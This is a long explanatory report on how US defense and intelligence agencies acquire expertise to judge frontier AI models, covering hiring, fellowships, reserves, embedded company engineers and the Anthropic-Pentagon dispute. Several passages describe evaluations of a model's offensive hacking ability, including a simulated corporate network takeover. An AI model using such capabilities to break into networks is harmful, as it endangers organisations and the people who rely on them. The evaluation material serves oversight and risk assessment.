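# Technical expertise gaps in defense, intelligence and foreign-policy agencies

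## What the expertise gap is and who does technical work in these agencies

U.S. defense, intelligence and foreign-policy agencies increasingly depend on AI systems that private companies build. Their officials have to choose among these systems, decide where staff may use them, and work out what a rival country could do with similar ones. Few of these officials have worked on such a system. The expertise gap is the difference between the technical knowledge an agency needs for its decisions and the knowledge its own staff can supply. Its size therefore depends on the decision. An office that wants a chatbot to summarize travel rules may have little or no gap, but the same office would have a wide one if the White House asked it whether a new model could break into a power company's network.

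### Why the makers know more

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To make one, a company gathers and filters an enormous amount of text and other data, trains a network on it for weeks or months using thousands of specialized chips, and then adjusts the network with further training. Its engineers learn which methods fail, and most of that knowledge stays inside the company. Customers usually use the finished model remotely, on computers that the developer or a cloud company runs, and can observe its inputs and outputs.

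Governments are almost absent from this work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses a hand-picked list of 95 notable models from 2025. Companies alone made 87, companies and universities together made five, and academia alone made one. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the size, amount of training data and training time for several of the largest models, so outsiders cannot reconstruct from public documents how the companies made them.

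Vinh Nguyen was the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and much of the government's cyber work. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz, Nguyen describes the United States as a major buyer of systems that it "did not design, cannot replicate," and would struggle to give up.

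### Four kinds of knowledge

People who complain that the government lacks "AI expertise" can mean different skills. One is building models, which includes knowing how to train them and what makes one version better than another. Another is testing them, which means designing a trial that reveals what a model can do and being honest about what the trial leaves out. A third is using models well, which requires knowing which tasks to give them and how to check their output. A fourth is judging what models mean for strategy, such as whether a new ability favors attackers or defenders and how soon an adversary will have it too.

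One person seldom has all these skills. A researcher who has trained frontier models may know nothing about how an air-defense crew works, and an analyst who has studied the Chinese military for twenty years may not be able to read a benchmark chart.

### An example: does a new model change cyber risk?

An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 makes the NSA's director responsible for deciding which AI systems count as a "covered frontier model," meaning one whose hacking capabilities warrant extra scrutiny. The director consults other offices first, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). Developers of covered models may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. But they cannot opt out of the assessment that determines whether a model is covered.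 The NSA makes that assessment with a classified benchmark, and the developer may never learn the result, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

Claude Mythos Preview shows what such a decision involves. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. (A successor, Mythos 5, followed in June.) *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also built a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with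 16 for the next best model.

AISI's test showed that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had let it in. It did not show whether the model could beat a well-defended system, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. A reader without testing knowledge could take the result as proof that the model can seize any company's network, which is much more than AISI claimed.

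Some knowledge of how models are built also helps, because a score applies only to one version of a model under one set of conditions. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at the cap. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, a saved state of a model from its training. It finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second simulation that the earlier checkpoint had failed to complete. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's partners had been using the stronger version since April. An official who relied on the first tests would therefore have judged a weaker model than the one those partners were already using.

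The next task is strategic judgment, for which the evidence was mixed. Epoch AI, a research group, distinguished exploiting known flaws from discovering unknown ones. It combined about fifteen benchmarks for exploitation and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It could not say how large the advance in discovery was. Serious flaws on record at 21 notable organizations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, which alone may explain much of the rise. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, reviewed the model's findings and identified one minor flaw and four false alarms.

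Epoch AI concluded that wide release of such abilities would force defenders to patch much faster. But officials can't learn from any benchmark how soon China will have an equivalent, or how to weigh the model's value to American hackers against the danger to American networks. The NSA has a stake in both offense and defense. Defense One, citing *The New York Times*, reported that the agency was using Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

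So the director's decision rests mainly on testing and strategic judgment, plus enough knowledge of how models are built to ask which version the testers used and how much computing they allowed it. Knowing how to use the model matters most afterwards, when other agencies must act on the risk. The agencies' response went badly in the spring of 2026. Senior technology officials complained anonymously that the White House cyber office had given them no direction on Mythos, and Anthropic ended up briefing them itself, according to Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026). One person familiar with the dispute cautioned that access alone would not solve the problem, since an agency would still have to confirm each flaw the model flagged and decide how to respond.

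The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, had no access to Mythos Preview in April. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was already using the model by then. CISA had full access by mid-June, but Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported that the White House had still not set clear parameters for using it.

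### Who does the technical work

Five groups of people do technical work for an American national security agency, on very different terms.

- Career civil servants hold lasting posts and normally stay when the administration changes. They carry most of an agency's memory of what it bought and why.
- Uniformed personnel do technical jobs as part of a military career, which usually moves them to a new post every few years. Some reach senior AI positions: Gen. Reid Novotny is chief AI officer at Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, as Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) mentions.
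- Contractors are people or firms that do an agency's work for pay without becoming its employees. They include forward-deployed engineers, whom a company sends to work inside a customer's organization and adapt its product there. Federal rules reserve certain decisions, such as awarding a contract, for government employees.
- Temporary appointees join for a limited time. A special government employee, for example, may serve up to 130 days in a year and keep an outside job, under modified ethics rules.
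- Outside advisers sit on boards and study panels. They can tell an agency that it is wrong, and the agency can ignore them.

In-house expertise means the knowledge of an agency's own employees and service members, excluding contractors and advisers. An agency can therefore have many skilled engineers working for it under contract and still have an expertise gap. The gap matters most when the agency is deciding whether to renew the contract that pays for those engineers.

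A security clearance is the government's permission to see classified information, granted after a background investigation. A classified network is a government computer network that is approved to carry secret information and is not connected to the internet. A chief AI officer is the official responsible for an agency's use and governance of AI. The intelligence community's chief AI officer must set testing standards for AI models, according to ETO AGORA's summary of *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, part of the annual defense law.

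The government also has a specialist testing body outside the national security agencies, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). When it announced new agreements in May, NIST (2026) said that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and that evaluators from other agencies may join the tests. It is less certain how much the rest of the government will learn from this work. A June letter from Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter* (2026), raised reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings.

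### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

The Trump administration's main policy on this subject is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which the president signed on June 5, 2026. It replaced NSM-25, a Biden-era memorandum, and applies to the Department of Defense (which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025), the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) traced the memorandum to a growing belief in the White House that these agencies adopt frontier AI too slowly.

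Three provisions deal with people. Agencies must use special hiring and pay authorities, along with new federal talent programs, to bring in technical AI staff faster. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, had 120 days, until October 3, to start setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve," a pool of experts from outside government who would help when needed. The director of national intelligence and the secretary of war had the same deadline to develop and implement a curriculum to teach relevant staff to use AI within the rules and to keep up with what frontier models can and cannot do. In December the Pentagon was still developing required AI training that an official called "very basic," Graham (2026) reported in *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel*.

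In the provision on access to models, the White House ordered defense and intelligence agencies to revise their purchasing within 120 days so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. The stated purpose was to close the "capability gap" between what the public can use and what is available to "our national security workforce," which implies that a member of the public might have had a better model than an intelligence analyst. Faster purchasing can close this gap in tools, but the gap also adds to the lack of expertise, because people learn little about a model they cannot try. A month before the order, the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet*.

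Much of the remaining text concerns testing and control. Defense and intelligence leaders must submit standard methods for testing AI, and officials must plan a test range for national security uses. The director of national intelligence must give priority to collecting and analyzing information on foreign AI. Contracts must prevent companies from disabling or materially changing a system the military relies on unless the government knows and approves. Agencies must drop companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though waivers of up to a year are allowed. The Pentagon must also update its directive on autonomous weapons. All of these tasks require people who understand the technology, including the lawyers and contracting officers who must decide what counts as a material change to a model.

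The memorandum sets no hiring target and provides no money, and agencies could already use the pay authorities it invokes. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official writing alongside Nguyen, saw more continuity than change from the Biden policy. He was less doubtful about the memorandum's wording than about whether the administration would carry it out.

### Four views of how to get the knowledge

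The memorandum combines remedies that their advocates often treat as rivals. Some want agencies to employ frontier AI experts themselves, arguing that only an employee can stay with a problem for years and share responsibility for the decision. Others would borrow experts through fellowships, reserves and companies that lend their engineers. They argue that the best people will not give up a career in industry, and that those who did would soon fall behind the frontier. A third group worries about who pays the borrowed experts, and would rather consult independent scientists who have clearances but no product to sell. A fourth would train existing staff, arguing that someone who knows the mission can learn enough about AI more easily than an AI researcher can learn the mission.

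Much of this disagreement is about facts. The case for borrowing experts would weaken if agencies could come close enough to industry pay and grant clearances in weeks. Special technology offices are a good investment only if they keep the experts they attract. Training does little for people who can't use current models because of secrecy rules, and it may never be enough for an official who must check a company's claims about its own product. The hardest question to settle is whether a lack of expertise has distorted threat assessments, the official judgments of what an adversary or a technology can do and how dangerous that is.

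## The case for employing frontier AI experts inside agencies

The best-known argument for employing experts comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a panel that Congress created in 2018. In *Technical Talent in Government*, a chapter of NSCAI's 2021 final report, the commissioners called the shortage of technical people in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies the "greatest impediment" to being ready for AI by 2025. They warned that an agency relying only on contractors for digital expertise will become "incapable of understanding the underlying technology well ..." to choose what to buy without the contractors' help. They also rejected the popular compromise of having officials manage projects and data while outsiders do all the development.

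The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) proposed that each large agency have a Digital Corps, modeled on the Army's Medical Corps, with its own promotion rules and training, so that data scientists could stay in technical work for decades. NSCAI thought that pay mattered less than the chance to do serious work with modern tools. It based that judgment on staff conversations with two Pentagon technology bodies in May 2019, long before companies began bidding for AI researchers as they do now. The commissioners also doubted that hiring alone could fill the gap, and wanted a new government academy to train civilians.

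Brundage and Bryson (2016), in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, had already called improving their expertise the "most important and obvious thing" governments could do to govern AI sensibly. They were writing about government in general, and gave the example of the Department of Transportation, which needed NASA's help to investigate Toyota's control systems after drivers reported that their cars were accelerating on their own. NASA could lend the department the skill it lacked, but frontier AI has no equivalent of NASA because no agency builds such models.

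Recent advocates put more weight on control. Jacqueline Viteznik, an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote in *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* that in-house expertise lets the government "understand and control the technologies" its operations depend on. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, reached much the same view. Its *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* lists three things experts would know: which systems to buy, how to fit them into government networks, and what new capabilities mean for strategy. Viteznik's evidence comes from reviews of the Pentagon's workforce. She does not compare purchases by offices with and without experts, which would be the most direct test of the claim.

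### What a buyer has to know

An agency buying an AI model first has to specify what it needs. If the model will summarize intelligence reports, officials must state which errors are tolerable, how often they may occur, and whether the company may change the model after delivery. Officials who can't write those terms will probably accept the seller's.

Next, the buyer has to test the model it receives. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, evaluators have to experiment with the software that gives the model tools and lets it work in stages, because a poor setup hides what the model can do. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or by brute force, and whether a failure was caused by a badly written question. The seller has the skill to do this but also has a reason to pick the setup that makes its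 product look best, so the expertise has to come from someone the seller does not control.

Finally, a buyer must sometimes reject a supplier. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined to loosen its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had been the first on classified military networks and that the military struggled to remove them from critical systems. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the move was nearly done. In late October, Toh and Mullins thought it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement.

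Officials refused Anthropic over the terms of use, not because in-house experts had found the product to be bad. More experts might have told officials beforehand how long a switch would take and what it would cost, which a buyer needs to know before threatening to leave. They would not have ended the dependence on Anthropic.

Experts also need a security clearance for classified work. The Treasury and CISA share responsibility with the NSA for the classified test of models' hacking abilities, according to Senator Budd's office. An expert without a clearance cannot help write that test or find out how a model scored on it. Clearances can take months, so an agency needs people who already hold one when a question comes up. NSCAI's *AI and the Future of National Intelligence* argues that analysts also need far more technical skill to judge what an adversary's scientists can do.

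This last step is the weakest support for employing experts directly, because contractors and advisers can also hold clearances. But only employees can make the decisions that federal rules reserve for government staff, and they are more likely to still be at the agency when a contract comes up for renewal.

### Why outside advice needs inside knowledge

The main theoretical objection to consulting outside experts as needed, instead of employing them, comes from the study of firms. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) argued that a firm needs related knowledge to recognize the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it to commercial ends, an ability the paper calls absorptive capacity. The paper starts with individuals, noting that students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students who had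 never programmed, partly because they already understood the concepts. Firms that do their own research likewise make better use of discoveries made elsewhere.

On this theory, hiring one outside expert is not enough. Cohen and Levinthal describe a "gatekeeper" who follows outside developments and translates them for colleagues, but the colleagues still need enough background to understand the translation. When a technology changes quickly and unpredictably, a single gatekeeper also can't tell which part of the organization needs which piece of news. Consultants and new recruits are of limited help, because much of what they need to know is how the particular organization works, which people learn only by working there.

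A firm that neglects a fast-moving field may end up in what Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout." Its staff no longer recognize signs that the field has become important, so its managers see no reason to invest. By the time they notice, catching up costs more and may not look worthwhile.

The evidence for the theory is less direct than its popularity suggests. Cohen and Levinthal reasoned that if research builds absorptive capacity, firms should adjust their research budgets to how much there is to learn in their industry and how hard it is to learn. They treated such a response as a sign that the capacity matters. This does not show that an air force with more machine-learning engineers will pick a better model.

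It is also uncertain whether the theory applies to government. Harvey, Skelcher and colleagues (2010), in *Absorptive Capacity in a Non-Market Environment*, proposed using it to explain why some public organizations perform badly, but the proposal still needed testing. Butler and Ferlie (2019), in *Developing Absorptive Capacity Theory for Public Service Organizations*, worked with an English police force and a local education partnership as their staff developed a tool for mapping who was helping and who was resisting a project. They kept the theory but modified it. They found that the organizations absorbed new knowledge where skilled people already inside them turned routines that blocked it into routines that helped. Mid-level project managers mattered most because they had some freedom and faced less political pressure from above.

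A result from two agencies and a project-management tool can't settle questions about frontier AI, but it does favor employees over visiting advisers, because the people who made the knowledge usable were those who knew the agency's routines. Lockout could also be worse in government, because a defense agency has no equivalent of the falling profits or market share that prompt a firm with little absorptive capacity to react. The agency may not discover that it chose badly until it is in a war.

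### Three levels of ambition

Supporters of employing experts inside agencies can have very different institutions in mind. The cheapest is a team of evaluators who test models that others have built. IFP estimated in 2026 that a minimal team at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, would need $26 million a year. A team able to do every task in the administration's AI Action Plan that falls to CAISI would need $84 million, roughly the price of one F-35 fighter. CAISI had about $15 million that year.

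IFP assumed a total cost of about $350,000 per employee, one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, and a computing budget equal to 8% of staff and overhead costs. Under these assumptions, the minimal team would have about 57 people and spend under $2 million on computing, and the full team would have about 185 people and spend under $6 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who is sponsoring a bill to put the center into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A similar team inside the NSA would probably cost more, because it would need clearances for everyone and computers on a classified network.

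Besides applying known tests, a research group would study why models behave as they do and invent new ways to measure or restrain them. Frontier companies employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security, while the government's teams are small and overextended, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025). At IFP's rate, a government group of 300 would cost about $105 million a year in staff alone. That figure is optimistic, since median pay for software engineers at AI companies is about twice the federal ceiling, according to the America First Policy Institute. Computing costs are harder to estimate. Evaluators can often test a finished model on the developer's machines, but researchers who want to retrain a model or examine its internal workings need a copy of it and many chips to run it on.

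The most ambitious option is for the government to build frontier models itself. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing such models, put the cost of training the best ones at the time at over $100 million each. It cited forecasts of $1 billion for a single model by 2027 and $10 billion by 2032. $1 billion would fund IFP's full evaluation team for almost twelve years. The government would also have to recruit people who know how to train such models, and nearly all of them work for the companies it would be trying to replace. NSCAI opposed outsourcing all development, but the software libraries, curated data and shared infrastructure it wanted for government staff are mostly what people need to build applications rather than frontier models.

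The argument about buying justifies employing the evaluators but little else. The argument from absorptive capacity gives some support to a research group, because firms learn a field largely by doing research in it. Government-built models make sense mainly if officials want to be free of suppliers. The dispute with Anthropic makes that wish understandable, but keeping several suppliers would provide some of the same protection for far less money.

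### Stale knowledge and small numbers

Critics object that frontier knowledge becomes outdated once an engineer leaves an AI company and stops seeing its unpublished experiments. Advocates usually answer that agencies can rotate staff, replacing people after a year or two with others whose knowledge is more current. CAISI already seeks guest researchers as well as ordinary employees, according to NIST. The U.S. Tech Force, a federal program announced in December 2025, plans cohorts of 1,000 fellows who serve for one or two years, according to the America First Policy Institute.

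Cohen and Levinthal only partly support this answer. They approved of the way Japanese firms moved research staff through marketing and manufacturing, but those assignments often lasted several years and stayed within one firm. They also cited evidence that new technical staff take considerable time to fit in. A fellow on a one-year term may leave just after becoming useful. Rotation therefore needs permanent employees who can put newcomers to work quickly and retain what the newcomers teach them.

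How quickly an expert's knowledge becomes outdated also depends on the job. Someone who trains models falls behind within months of leaving a company, but a government tester may stay current because they see confidential results from every developer, which no single company does. *Certified Safe* identifies the same advantage for a regulator.

But the tests also go out of date, so an evaluation team will probably have to keep writing new ones, and to keep the people who can write them. *Certified Safe* notes that models outgrow virtually all benchmarks within a few years, and models went from solving none of the British government's expert-level hacking puzzles to solving most of them in about a year. IFP expects that CAISI could build most of its tests early and run them for many years, which would free staff for other work, but that looks too hopeful.

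Another objection is that agencies need very few experts. *Certified Safe* suggests that developers could do much of the testing themselves, perhaps with automated tests from the more trusted companies. Only senior supervisors, especially those who decide on approvals, would then need rare technical knowledge. The workload would be small, since few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and academics could help with particular cases.

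The best evidence against this idea comes from the same proposal, which takes the Federal Aviation Administration as its model. The FAA employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists to certify aircraft, yet Boeing still tried to evade the rules when it certified the 737 MAX. If the seller runs the tests, somebody in the government has to notice when it has chosen easy ones, and a junior engineer reading the raw results is more likely to notice than the official who signs the approval. An agency may need only a few dozen people with rare skills, but it needs many more who can understand their advice.

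An employer can tell its experts to keep quiet, a drawback of employment that neither reply addresses. By November 2026 CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to write the center into law, partly to protect its mission when administrations change. That might keep the experts in their jobs, but it would not oblige the officials above them to publish or act on the experts' findings.

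## The case for borrowing experts through fellowships, reserves and company engineers

A frontier engineer's knowledge soon goes out of date in a permanent government job, and borrowing engineers avoids this problem. An engineer on a two-year tour arrives with recent knowledge and can return to industry to renew it, while one who advises part-time never leaves industry. Some questions also come up too rarely to justify a career post. An agency may badly need someone who has trained a frontier model, but have work for that person only three weeks a year.

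The case for borrowing experts dates back at least to 1961, when President Kennedy told Congress that government needed "part-time experts to help deal with problems of increasing complexity." The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) quotes him with approval. The main advocate today is Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). In *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (2026), he points out that the federal workforce is less than 2% of the American total, and argues that making people choose between a federal career and a private one cuts the government off from everyone else.

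Borrowing engineers also has financial advantages. Technology companies pay their staff partly in stock that vests, meaning employees come to own it in stages. People who resign usually lose their unvested stock, so leaving for a civil service career can cost an engineer far more than the difference in salary. A leave of absence avoids that loss, and the agency gets someone already trained at a company's expense.

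### Fellowships, exchanges and the Tech Force

The older routes are small. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities and some nonprofits can lend staff to an agency for up to two years, extendable to four. The U.S. Digital Corps, a fellowship for early-career technologists, had 70 fellows in its 2024 cohort, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (Robles, 2026) reports that the program's largest class so far graduated in July 2026.

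The Pentagon also exchanges staff with companies. The Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places Appendix 2* (2021) summarizes the rules. Companies cannot recover a visiting employee's salary through federal contracts, so the visitor costs the Pentagon little. Visitors must disclose their finances and may not see nonpublic information that has business value. Unless the secretary requests it, they may not supervise Pentagon staff or do work that the law reserves for government employees. These rules make the exchange fairly safe, but they also keep visitors away from rival companies' bids, where their ability to judge technical claims could help the Pentagon most.

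The U.S. Tech Force is much larger. OPM recruits and screens the candidates, and each agency hires and pays the ones it wants. Most are early-career engineers, who earn $150,000 to $200,000 a year. More than 100 managers are to come from over twenty companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir, and many will probably be on leave from those companies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026).

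The Tech Force recruited slowly at first. It had placed 10 people in agencies by May 2026 and about 60 by June, but it reached roughly 500 by mid-November, half its goal for the first cohort, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Kupor said the program was "going really well."

Even at full size, the program would do little for an agency that has to judge frontier models. The Institute for Law & AI found that it concentrates on modernizing old government systems and that its list of likely projects does not include evaluating AI models. A talented 25-year-old who rebuilds a payments database is useful, but doesn't bring the government inside knowledge of how models are trained. The argument that borrowed experts bring current knowledge applies better to the managers in the program, and only to those who come from a company that builds frontier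 models.

### War Force and Detachment 201

On June 30, 2026, OPM and the Pentagon announced War Force, a branch of the Tech Force solely for defense work. They aim to hire hundreds of engineers for it, on top of the Tech Force's 1,000, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon seeks to hire 'hundreds' of software engineers for 2-year tours*. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) expects to use many of them. Recruits serve two years, extendable to four, and can earn nearly $200,000 a year, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump administration announces 'War Force' effort*.

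Some engineers will work inside military units, adapting AI and other software to what the unit does. OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance* requires applicants to be citizens who can obtain a Secret or Top Secret clearance. The Institute for Law & AI puts the usual wait for a clearance at two to six months or more. An engineer who starts work before the clearance arrives could spend six months of a two-year tour unable to see classified material, although an interim clearance would shorten the wait.

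The Army recruited more senior people. In June 2025 it commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve and put them in a new unit, Detachment 201. They were Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer. The Army wanted them as part-time advisers for about 120 hours a year.

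Three weeks is enough time to tell a general that a plan is technically unworkable, but not enough to build anything. Seniority also makes conflicts of interest harder to manage, because a chief technology officer has a stake in much more of what the Army buys than a junior engineer does.

### The AI National Security Strategic Reserve

The reserve that President Trump ordered in June 2026 comes closest to the ideal of an expert who never leaves industry. A client alert by the law firm Crowell & Moring, published on Mondaq, noted that the memorandum did not explain how the government would create the reserve. Small Wars Journal (2026) called the concept "novel and untested" and predicted problems with clearances, intellectual property and pay.

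The first details of the reserve came from a draft recruitment page that OPM briefly published at scout.gov on December 1, two months after the deadline for starting work on the reserve. The Washington Sun obtained screenshots, and Wolfram (2026) relays its report in *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency*. Members would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies. According to the draft, they would explain to officials when advanced models can be trusted, when they break down, and what that means for critical systems. They would need citizenship and a security clearance, and would probably serve as special government employees. An OPM spokesperson said that staff had published the draft in error but that it reflected the president's order.

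According to the draft, OPM was still working on conflict-of-interest rules with federal ethics officials. Officials said that members would never advise on matters tied to their own employers. That promise would be hard to reconcile with the reserve's purpose, because so few companies build frontier models. If a Google model fails in a military system, the people outside government who understand it best work for Google and could not advise. OpenAI engineers could, but they know less about the model, and their employer would gain from a negative finding. The reserve would work best on questions that don't directly involve an American developer, such as what a new Chinese model can do.

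The idea was not entirely new. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed a civilian digital reserve whose members would work for the government at least 38 days a year. Members of Congress introduced a bill for a similar reserve that year and again in 2023, but it did not become law. Dan Meyer, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, told the Sun that unpaid service under strict ethics rules "has been tried, and it has been difficult."

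The 2021 proposal had one advantage over the draft, which is that its members would have served every year whether or not anything had gone wrong, giving them time to learn how an agency works. Under the draft, an adviser might not meet the people who need help until an emergency is under way.

### Anthropic's engineers at the NSA

Companies also lend engineers directly to help customers use what they have bought. In June 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six forward-deployed engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations, according to *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026). *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) reports that the engineers show NSA officials how to use the model and build custom applications for it.

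Much about their role remains unknown, including whether they take part in live operations or only set up and customize the software. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) noted that the NSA's use of Mythos in offensive missions was itself unconfirmed. An engineer who only configures software can hand it over and leave, but if operations depend on that engineer from day to day, a private company has a part in American hacking and could withdraw its help.

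The NSA has some of the government's best technical staff, yet it wanted help from six of the people who made Mythos. This is good evidence for borrowing experts, because even so few people with the right knowledge can evidently help a lot. The NSA could not have found six people who knew Mythos from the inside through ordinary recruitment, however much it spent, because everyone with that knowledge worked for Anthropic.

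### Conflicts of interest

Federal law makes it a crime for executive branch employees to take outside pay for their government work. OPM feared that an engineer on leave from a company might break this law if their company stock kept vesting. In March 2026 the Justice Department decided that such vesting is generally lawful if the company awarded the stock for earlier work and does not treat the engineer differently because of the government job.

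The opinion depends on OPM's example of a mid-level employee of a large, publicly traded company who works on "discrete technology projects" and makes no policy. At OPM's request, the Justice Department also assumed that the employee would stay out of any matter affecting the company. It did not examine executives' pay packages or the stock that start-ups give their staff.

Frontier AI fits this example badly. OpenAI, one of the participating companies, was not publicly traded, so it is unclear how much the opinion protects its employees. The promise to keep borrowed staff out of policy also looks doubtful in defense work, since the War Force announcement offered recruits access to "policymaking and national-scale impact" (Tucker, 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*). Making policy creates a conflict of interest for a recruit who still owns a company's stock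 and expects to return there, but not for one who has cut all ties with industry.

Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, objected to people advising the government on AI while holding AI stock. "In the Bush administration, this would have been a no-go," he told Nextgov/FCW. The watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington wrote in *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor's potential financial conflicts of interest* that it was unclear what safeguards would apply when Tech Force staff return to industry.

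Kupor answers that OPM would not put people from industry in a position to make purchasing decisions, according to Fortune (2026). This addresses the decision but not the work that leads up to it. Even without a role in purchasing decisions, an engineer who spends two years building a unit's software around one company's model makes the unit much more likely to buy from that company again.

Supporters argue more convincingly that borrowed staff who become federal employees, even temporarily, come under the criminal ethics laws, while employees of ordinary contractors mostly do not. Agencies already get a great deal of technical advice from contractors, and a Tech Force manager may be more closely regulated than they are. This argument is weaker for forward-deployed engineers, who normally remain employees of their company.

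### What is left when a tour ends

Borrowed experts take most of what they know with them when they leave. The Institute for Law & AI thought it unclear how two-year terms would lead to lasting change in the federal workforce. Cynthia Brown, senior ethics counsel at the same watchdog group, asked Nextgov/FCW why the government was replacing its existing workforce with people who might still owe something to an outside employer.

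The Defense Department lost about 7,600 information technology employees, according to Defense News' *Pentagon launches 'War Force' campaign in push for software engineers*. If War Force hired 760 engineers, it would replace a tenth of them, and only for a few years. Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists told the Sun that temporary advisers were a "band aid" when agencies lacked skilled staff of their own.

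Supporters reply that many of these people would never have joined for longer, so their short terms should be compared with leaving the jobs unfilled. Some may also stay. The Institute for Law & AI wants a rule that would give former Tech Force members up to three years to apply for civil service jobs without competing against the public. It also suggests sending civil servants to technology companies for a year or two.

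The second proposal looks more promising for the national security agencies. A civil servant who returns from a company already has a clearance, knows how the agency makes decisions, and is less likely to leave just as the new knowledge becomes useful. But a frontier company would have to let a government employee see its unpublished work, and it may prefer to offer less sensitive work.

### When the lender and the borrower fall out

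An agency that depends on a company it no longer trusts can end up in court with it, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and each side has since won a court ruling.

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its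 Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government has a serious point about control, because a commander who relies on a model in wartime cannot have its maker deciding which missions it may support. The June White House memorandum calls for a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict." Anthropic also has a serious case, because a company that lends its engineers and its most dangerous model to a spy agency has good reason to care what the agency does with them. If stating limits openly can get a supplier blacklisted, other companies will learn not to voice doubts about a use, and those doubts are part of the expertise the government is trying to borrow.

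In June, the NSA was taking help from Anthropic's engineers while the Defense Department, which the NSA belongs to, called the company a risk. Small Wars Journal described the arrangement as legally murky. Critics of borrowing can fairly say that the NSA had come to need a supplier its own department wanted to drop. Supporters can answer that the arrangement went ahead despite the dispute, and that without the engineers the agency would have been worse at using the model but just as dependent on Anthropic. It is unclear whether the engineers stayed after the September ruling.

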